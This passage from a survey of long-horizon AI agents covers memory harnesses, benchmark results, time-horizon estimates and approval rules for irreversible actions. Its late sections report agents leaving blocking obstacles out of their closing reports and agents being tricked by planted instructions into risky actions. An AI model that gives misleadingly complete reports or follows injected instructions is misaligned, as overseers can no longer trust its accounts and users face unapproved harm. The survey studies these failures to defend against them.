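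The agent picks one gap to work on, acts, and drafts an updated belief from the result. A separate call to the same model then checks the draft for internal contradictions and conflicts with the evidence, and the agent revises the draft before saving it.

PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck. Over the last eight updates, let $P$ be the share of initial gaps that have stayed open (taking whichever kind of gap gives the worse score), $S$ the share of updates without progress, and $R$ a measure of how often the same situation recurs. The health score is

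$$H = 1 - P\max(S, R),$$

and PoS steps in when $H$ is 0.25 or less. If the only gap stays open throughout and six of the eight updates bring no progress, then $P = 1$ and $S = 0.75$, so $H$ is at most 0.25. The harness then adds an instruction that fits the problem. In one case, an agent kept searching logs without learning whether a slow inventory service was waiting for its database or was itself overloaded. PoS told it to stop repeating the search and find evidence that would separate the two explanations. It looked at processor activity and eventually submitted the correct diagnosis.

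The table gives success rates for Qwen3.7-Plus. LOCA-Bench contains office and data tasks with long inputs, RCA-100 contains failures in online services to diagnose, and ClinDiag contains medical cases.

| Benchmark | Full history | PoS | PoS without belief checks | PoS without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
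| RCA-100 | 24.3% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| ClinDiag | 38.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 42.4% |

PoS also beat the full history and four other methods with Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. But on LOCA-Bench, PoS without belief checks did about as well as the full history for Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3, and slightly worse for Kimi-K3. On that benchmark at least, writing beliefs down helped little unless they were also checked.

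The checking takes a lot of computation. On RCA-100, PoS used 5.1 times as many tokens as the agent with the full history. Luo and colleagues didn't test that agent with the same number of tokens, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. On ALFWorld they also limited each reply to 512 tokens, which left the ordinary agent little room to work out the state. And an accurate record doesn't help a model that can't interpret it. In many of the failed medical cases, the agent had received the right information but lacked the knowledge to make the diagnosis.

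### Opening old records when they matter

A belief that describes only the present can lose details that matter later. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. Hotel B later drops to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would cost $240 in total. An agent with the full history might overlook the cancellation fee, a summary might have dropped it, and a search of stored notes might not return it.

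FlowState stores short entries of five types: the user's preferences, tool results, facts about particular things, the agent's judgements, and outputs it can reuse. Entries link to each other and to the original tool results. For example, the model can follow links from the decision to book hotel A to the cancellation terms. When a new request arrives, the model receives only an index with a one-line summary of each old entry. It can retrieve a full entry, which appears at the next step with the names of linked entries.

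The model writes and revises entries for the current request as it works. It can't change entries from earlier requests, so an outdated entry stays in the store, and the model has to notice that a newer one replaces it. The model may also never open an entry if the summary doesn't show why the entry matters.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState beat an agent with the full history on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks, while using 43 per cent fewer tokens. Complete successes rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, but the shopping and travel tasks remained almost unsolved, with success rising from 0 to 5.3 per cent in shopping and from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent in travel planning. The share of subtasks solved is more informative here, and in shopping it rose from 21 to 43 per cent. On τ³-Bench, which simulates customer service, the pass rate rose from 58 to 78 per cent for airline tasks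 and from 74 to 82 per cent for retail.

Li and colleagues also removed each half of the design in turn. When they gave the model every stored entry in full, shopping progress rose slightly to 45 per cent, but the model completed fewer whole tasks and used 2.6 times as many tokens. When fixed rules wrote the entries at the end of each subtask, rather than the model as it worked, progress fell to 32 per cent and no shopping or travel task succeeded. The content of the entries therefore mattered as well as the ability to look them up.

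### A manager that trusts only the auditor

In PoS and FlowState, the agent that acts also writes the record. If it wrongly believes that it has finished something, the error can enter the record and mislead every later step. LongHorizon-Harness, the system that Ma and colleagues built around their idea of task state, splits the work between three roles:

1. A manager, which can't touch the computer, reads the record and writes instructions for one subtask, including how to tell when it is done.
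2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, and the harness discards its transcript afterwards.
3. An auditor with read-only access inspects the actual files and programs.

The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it. The cycle then repeats, up to 25 times.

In one task, an ordinary Claude Code agent recognised that a dialog in a network-analysis program wasn't responding, yet kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. With the same model, LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failure and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence instead of returning to the dialog. The ordinary agent scored 0.59, and LongHorizon-Harness scored 0.92.

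The ordinary Claude Code agent was also the baseline for Qwen3.7-Plus on two benchmarks. With the new harness, the model's pass rate rose from 51.8 to 80.7 per cent on WeaveBench, whose tasks mix graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks, the model completed 8.3 per cent of tasks with the new harness, compared with 2.8 per cent in the benchmark's official results. But the agent in the official results could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while the new harness also had a command line.

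Ma and colleagues didn't remove the harness's parts one at a time, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from the record, the fresh contexts, the audits or the additional attempts. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench but 24 per cent fewer on Terminal-Bench. Luo and colleagues tested it independently and found less consistent gains. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it did better than giving the model the full history on all four of their benchmarks, but it did slightly worse with Kimi-K3 on LOCA-Bench and with GLM-5.3 on RCA-100 and ClinDiag.

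An audit helps only if the auditor has access to the success criteria. On some Terminal-Bench tasks, the tests applied hidden thresholds, and the harness could verify a wrong answer with high confidence. The auditor can also confirm an outdated state when new information from the user does not replace old evidence.

### A second model that interrupts

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure much like shallow integration, in which information that should shape the next action stops doing so, even though it may still be in the context. The paper adds a second model, the memory agent, which monitors the first as it works.

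At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of facts and past attempts. It then updates the store and may write a short reminder, which the acting model sees for only one step. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the tool's records listed the customer as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the acting model paid compensation based on the customer's claim. With it, the acting model received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

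With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent, or seven more tasks. Its score on τ²-Bench, another set of customer-service tasks, rose from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent. Opus is the stronger model, so Sonnet may have benefited from Opus's judgement as well as from better memory. When Opus acted with a second copy of itself as the memory agent, the gains were smaller, at 2.4 and 2.5 points.

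Bad reminders can do harm. Some stated a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks. In another test, using an untrained 27-billion-parameter model as the memory agent slightly lowered the acting model's score.

### Better state or a well-timed reminder?

Wu and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They varied what Sonnet received on τ²-Bench, with Opus as the memory agent throughout.

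| What the acting model receives | All 278 tasks | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| The whole store at every step, no reminders | 58.6% | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Reminders written without a store | 60.8% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminders written from the store | 61.2% | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% |

Reminders without a store achieved nearly all of the overall gain, while the store without reminders achieved a little over half. The record may still matter, because the store seemed to help in airline tasks, though it seemed to hurt in telecom, and each task was a single conversation. The reminders without a store also came from a strong model that had just read the recent messages, so they still contained information about the state.

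A reminder with no useful content probably wouldn't have worked. In the meal-plan experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a note with the correct value helped considerably, but an empty note changed nothing. Luo and colleagues found that instructions fitted to the problem worked better than a general request to recover. Even an accurate record isn't sufficient, though. In the file-lock task, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in a third of its attempts with a correct table of locks directly before the command.

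PoS and FlowState improved on agents that had the complete history, so their gains must come from selecting and organising that information or from the extra computation. The list of past edits in RefactorBench is harder to interpret because the harness had hidden most of the history, so the list may have helped by restoring lost information. Most plausibly, a record helps when it shows the model the right fact just before a decision that depends on it. An experiment could test this by keeping the timing of the reminders fixed and varying whether their content is correct, outdated or empty.

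### Ten days on one task

These benchmarks run for hours at most. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-day campaign in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. The result was that when models learn from examples generated by older versions of themselves, training collapses if the examples are past a certain age, but a mathematical correction keeps it stable.

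The design allows for a session ending at any moment. A timer starts a new session, which reads a short file containing the current position, the person's standing decisions, the plan, the open questions and a card for each active experiment. The session applies rules fixed in advance, such as when to stop an experiment, and hands detailed work to other sessions. It reads at most forty lines of any log, and the harness blocks it from finishing until it has updated the file. If a separate journal contains newer entries than the file, the journal takes precedence.

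Over the ten days, the agent went through 211 of these cycles and 47 context resets. It ran about 40 experiments, used 2,215 GPU hours (hours on the specialised chips that train models) and referred 25 matters to the person. Training collapsed at both model sizes without the correction and remained stable with it, as in the original study.

Written rules also changed later behaviour. One worker session ended while the job it was watching was still running, which can leave expensive hardware idle. Every later brief included an instruction not to do this. When another session ended too early, a check was added to the harness to keep sessions open while their jobs were running, and the failure didn't recur.

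The counts come from the project's own log and measure activity and the final outcome. Nijkamp and colleagues judge that the agent "kept the thread" across every reset, but they don't count decisions based on outdated records. No second agent did the same task without the files, so the campaign can't show how much the files contributed. They call the campaign "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". One success doesn't establish a success rate or show how the agent would handle a question whose answer nobody knew. Here the agent had a published result to aim for, and it went through four redesigns of the environment for the final comparison. Reviewer sessions without access to the conversation checked the plans and evidence and made seven critical findings, so the design included some protection against the agent misleading itself.

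### Should the ability live in the model or the harness?

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that the ability to continue without forgetting is a property of the harness. Their best argument is that a long enough task will exceed any context and outlast any running process. A larger context only postpones the problem, and a model with fixed weights can't carry information across a restart unless something outside the model has stored it. Storing the information in files also lets a person or another program inspect and correct it.

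Ma and colleagues take a middle position, that capability belongs to the model and harness together. They compared both on 17 WeaveBench game tasks.

| Model | Claude Code alone | With LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 (16.5 million tokens) | 0.809 (11.1 million) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.524 (10.7 million tokens) | 0.733 (34.3 million) |

The figures are average scores and tokens per task. Qwen with the better harness scored higher than Opus without it, but used about twice as many tokens. Opus used fewer tokens with the harness than without it, probably because its subtasks more often passed the audit the first time.

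The model still matters, because in all of these systems a language model wrote the records and decided what to store and when an old entry was relevant. A weak model can therefore fill a well-designed store with errors. Better models may also need less help from an external record. On ALFWorld, PoS added 26 points for Qwen3.7-Plus but only 4 for GLM-5.3, which already succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the full history. On RCA-100, however, GLM-5.3 gained 17 points and Qwen gained 15.

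If the model's judgement is the weak point, developers can train it. *RECAP* (2026) trains a model to write its own summaries as part of learning the task. This is difficult, the paper explains, because the reward comes only at the end, after many more actions and perhaps several more summaries, so it gives little indication of which summary helped or hurt. Wu and colleagues trained only the memory agent, focusing on the moments most likely to affect the outcome. The 27-billion-parameter model had been a hindrance before training, but afterwards it raised another model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 37.6 to 41.1 per cent, or three more tasks out of 85.

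Both sides can be right, because storing information is different from deciding what to do with it. Anything that has to survive a restart must be stored outside the context, including a payment agent's idempotency keys. But a harness that preserves a key may still depend on the model to attach it to the next request.

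## Delegating long engineering work

Agents still finish a lot of long engineering work, even though they don't track every consequence of their actions. As of late 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company would lose that benefit if it waited for agents to track every consequence, so it has to decide which work to delegate and what checks to use.

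### How long the tasks can be

The research organisation METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. The agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. In its simplest form the curve is

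$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is $h$. It measures difficulty and not the time the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with a long 50 per cent horizon can still have a short horizon at the reliability a company would want. If $h = 40$ hours and, for easy arithmetic, $\beta = 1$, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 10-hour task, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes 80 per cent horizons but not 99 per cent ones, which would take many more tasks to measure, so the 24-minute figure is only an extrapolation from the assumed curve.

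Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this. In the suite that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

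The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, assuming that METR's human times are inexact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined data in which 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

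These tasks require an agent to use what its earlier steps revealed. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". An agent that ignored its own history would be very unlikely to have a horizon of a week on such tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could do them separately.

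### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score nearly all of the work. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often need less time. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring covered the work as a whole instead of only what an algorithm could check. Because the tasks are self-contained, they don't include later requests that expose a bad design, as SlopCodeBench's tasks do.

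The November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher criticism, comparing horizons of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One comparison implies an internal horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes.

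The gap is so large that it probably doesn't come from ability alone. However, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate index of model capability, not from METR's own runs. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection he discusses. If more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no agent could reach 80 per cent at any length. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall. Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

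The two sets of results are compatible if agents do best on work that resembles METR's tasks, which supply everything the agent needs and have a clear test of success. Even when a project as a whole is messy, a company can often give the agent a piece of it that has those properties.

METR also found that success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps only sometimes. A company will learn more from recording which kinds of task its agent finishes than from the average success rate.

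### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Most software projects require more of a change than passing tests. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, may reject a working change because it duplicates an existing function or breaks the project's conventions. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around that decision. For the original version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote grading criteria for 150 tasks. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in review. Cognition reports that its grading accepts bad solutions 81 per cent less often than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an established coding benchmark.

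Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the criteria in a later version of the benchmark, which cover whether a change behaves correctly, breaks anything, builds cleanly, and fits the project's style and conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 49.1 per cent for that model, the best in the company's comparison. The original benchmark reported an overall score separately from the pass rate, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would merge half of the model's changes. A model with this score still leaves a lot of work for whoever reviews its changes.

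Writing criteria of this quality takes a lot of work. Each of the original tasks took about 40 hours of effort, far more than most teams would spend describing a single change.

### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes first-hand a much larger job. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about two weeks on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The result, roughly 100,000 lines of code, could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000 in model use.

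Carlini left the programming to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. His hardest problem was dividing the work. Compiling Linux was one huge task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. He solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of its share of the files, and different agents could look for different bugs.

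Towards the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests to block such changes. He still couldn't get the agents to overcome several limitations. The compiler depended on GCC for part of the code that starts Linux, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off.

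A C compiler is unusually well suited to this way of working because the language has a detailed specification and large collections of tests, and GCC can supply the right answer for almost any input. The agent in the ten-day research campaign described earlier had a similar advantage because it was reproducing a published result. Most companies asking for new software don't have known correct answers to check it against.

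We also can't estimate a success rate from a single success. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark better suited to this. It has 34 very long tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, and each model gets five attempts of up to 20 hours at every task.

### Obstacles missing from the report

Someone who delegates days of work to an agent will mostly see its closing report. In LIMBO, that report was usually wrong when an action had happened twice, though most of those agents had no way of knowing about the duplicate. OpenAI measured a less excusable omission in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

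A user might ask an agent to change how a program calculates tax and check the result against a file of old invoices. If the agent can't find the file, it might write the new code, run the ordinary tests and report that they all pass. Every sentence in the report would be true, but the reader would assume that the agent had checked the invoices.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The models can evidently report an obstacle but don't always do so unprompted, much as Zhang's models needed a reminder before they used what they knew about a record. Adding such instructions is one of the easiest precautions discussed here, and OpenAI's own tests support it. A harness could also attach its own list of failed commands to the report, so that the reader doesn't depend on the model's selection. This suggestion is an inference, and the list would be tedious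 to read because agents run many commands that fail harmlessly.

### Forty dependent steps

A small calculation shows how much checks can be worth. Suppose a job has 40 steps, each building on the ones before, and every step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that nobody notices. By the compounding formula, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

Now suppose a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five. Only 0.2 per cent of steps then leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises to

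$$0.998^{40} \approx 0.92.$$

With such checks, the agent could take about 200 steps before its chances fell back to 67 per cent.

The example assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that any uncorrected error ruins the job. Real errors tend to cluster. If half of all jobs have no errors and the other half have a 2 per cent error rate per step, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but 72 per cent of jobs succeed without any checks.

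It also assumes that each check comes before the next step uses the result, that repairs always work, and that the check catches every kind of error equally well. The last assumption is the most doubtful when the agent writes its own checks. Suppose half of the errors come from misreading the user's request. A test based on the same misreading will pass, so the check catches none of those errors, though it still catches four in five of the others. Then 0.6 per cent of steps leave an uncaught error, and the chance of success falls from 92 per cent to 79 per cent.

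Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, a 40-step job will produce on average about 0.8 false alarms, while the check catches only about 0.3 real errors. A person or model has to investigate every alarm, and an agent that tries to fix a correct step may break it.

### Dividing the work and keeping the old tests

Testing after every step is seldom practical, because many steps leave the code unable to pass a test. After the agent renames `get_total` in `orders.py`, the program is broken until the agent updates all three callers. The agent should therefore change the definition and its callers as one piece of work, with a test at the end. When the code should work at intermediate points in a job, more frequent tests reduce the amount of work built on an error. If the only test comes after 40 steps, an error has on average about 20 later steps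 built on it when it is found. Testing every ten steps reduces that to about five.

The experimental support for splitting work up is indirect, because Ma and colleagues didn't test the subtasks in LongHorizon-Harness separately. Carlini's use of GCC is convincing, but it is only one case. Splitting work up requires extra computation, as well as effort to define when each piece is finished.

Tests for earlier features should stay in place and run after every change, because several benchmarks recorded regressions. None of those studies compared the same agents on the same project with and without old tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

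Even many tests aren't enough if the agent wrote them all, since they may be based on the same misreading of the request. It makes sense to keep the user's original requirements next to the tests, so that the agent can compare the two in a later session. Tests also need updating when a user reverses an earlier request, because an agent that trusts an outdated test will undo the new work.

### Reading the state back and making repeats harmless

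An agent should check the result of an earlier step before taking a step that depends on it. Gemini CLI's user would probably have kept his files if the agent had listed the new folder before moving anything into it. LIMBO provides better evidence that checking helps. When an immediate lookup could show what had happened, frontier models that checked first almost never repeated an action that had already succeeded.

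Each lookup uses a call and some space in the context. Its result can be misleading while a request is still pending, and the agent may not use what it reads. Some of these checks are better left to the harness, which can refuse to run a command until the folder it needs exists. This works whether or not the model has kept track of the folder, but someone has to write the rule in advance.

For requests that may take effect late or twice, the safeguard belongs in the tool. Of the practices here, this one has the strongest experimental support. Li calculated that with LIMBO's original services, even an ideal wrapper that could see every request still in flight would get each effect to happen exactly once in only 87 per cent of runs, because nothing on the agent's side can stop the network from delivering a request twice. When every action accepted an idempotency key and the harness attached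 the keys, the figure was 99 per cent.

Whoever runs the service has to store the keys and recognise repeated requests. A company can do this for its own systems but not for other firms' services. If a service doesn't support keys, the agent may have to stop and report that the outcome is unknown.

### Which actions need approval

No tool can make every action harmless, so a person should approve the irreversible ones. Models are poor at identifying these actions. The small office agent, for example, rarely asked before sending an email. The harness should therefore enforce the approval rule. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting actions into five reversibility classes. They drafted ratings for 536 tools, and by default they require a person's approval for anything in the top three classes.

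| Class | What it covers | Tools | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading only | 333 | No |
| R1 | Changes the agent can undo exactly | 31 | No |
| R2 | Changes it can undo apart from a small, accepted difference | 18 | Yes |
| R3 | Destructive changes inside the system without such a remedy | 39 | Yes |
| R4 | Anything sent to outsiders, and any call the rule doesn't recognise | 115 | Yes |

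A change belongs in R1 only if the full previous state is on record, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the changed version or acted on it. The class can depend on the details of a call as well as on the tool. For example, editing a private file counts as R1 if the harness has saved a copy first, but if saving the copy fails, the edit falls back to its original class.

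Waghmare and Sufi show that restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. They had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work. A method that merged the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added, even though the database then looked as it had before the agent started. Later changes may therefore make an agent's action harder to undo, which is another reason to check long jobs along the way.

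Requiring human approval interrupts an agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs, recorded from office and customer-service tasks, and counted how often a version of their rule would have required a person's approval. This version also required approval before any call that could send data out after the agent had read some. The replay produced 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run, or roughly one for every five tool calls. At that rate, an engineering job with 300 calls would stop about 65 times.

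Asking before every action that changes something would have produced 1,895 questions, so the finer classes didn't reduce the number of questions on these tasks. They might reduce it in software work, where many changes are edits to files that the harness can copy first. A person who gets 65 questions a day may start approving them without reading them, and the replay couldn't test for that because nobody answered the questions.

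The rule was better at identifying when the agent should ask. In 29 of the recorded attacks, the researchers could identify the action that planted instructions had tricked the agent into taking. Under their rule, the agent would have asked about all 29 actions, compared with 18 if it had asked before every change. The rule covers the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible data leak.

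The case for requiring approval before irreversible actions still rests mostly on inference, because the replay shows when a person could have stepped in but not whether they would have decided correctly. Classifying actions by how hard they are to undo also takes care. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI model's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. A company would do well to start with the few actions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as payments, messages to customers, deletions without a backup and releases.

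### Reviewing the design as well as the results

Code that passes its tests may still be hard to change next time. If prices are stored as whole euros, a reviewer who knows that customers will soon want to see cents can object in the first week, when the correction is small.

No experiment covered here compares projects with and without such a review, so this too is an inference. The closest evidence argues against relying on code metrics, since the complexity reports of Chapados and colleagues didn't raise the number of tests passed. A reviewer should therefore spend less time on the size of functions than on decisions that later work will build on, such as how the program stores its data, which parts depend on which others, and what the agent assumed when the request was unclear.

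Other models can do some of the design review. In the ten-day campaign, separate reviewer sessions made seven critical findings about the plans and evidence. But these reviewers can only take into account what the company plans to build next if somebody has written it down. Design review therefore still requires experienced people who know the project, and it takes more of their time as agents write code faster. A team can reduce that time by having the agent propose its design in a page or two before it starts, since a bad decision is easiest to change when no code depends on it.
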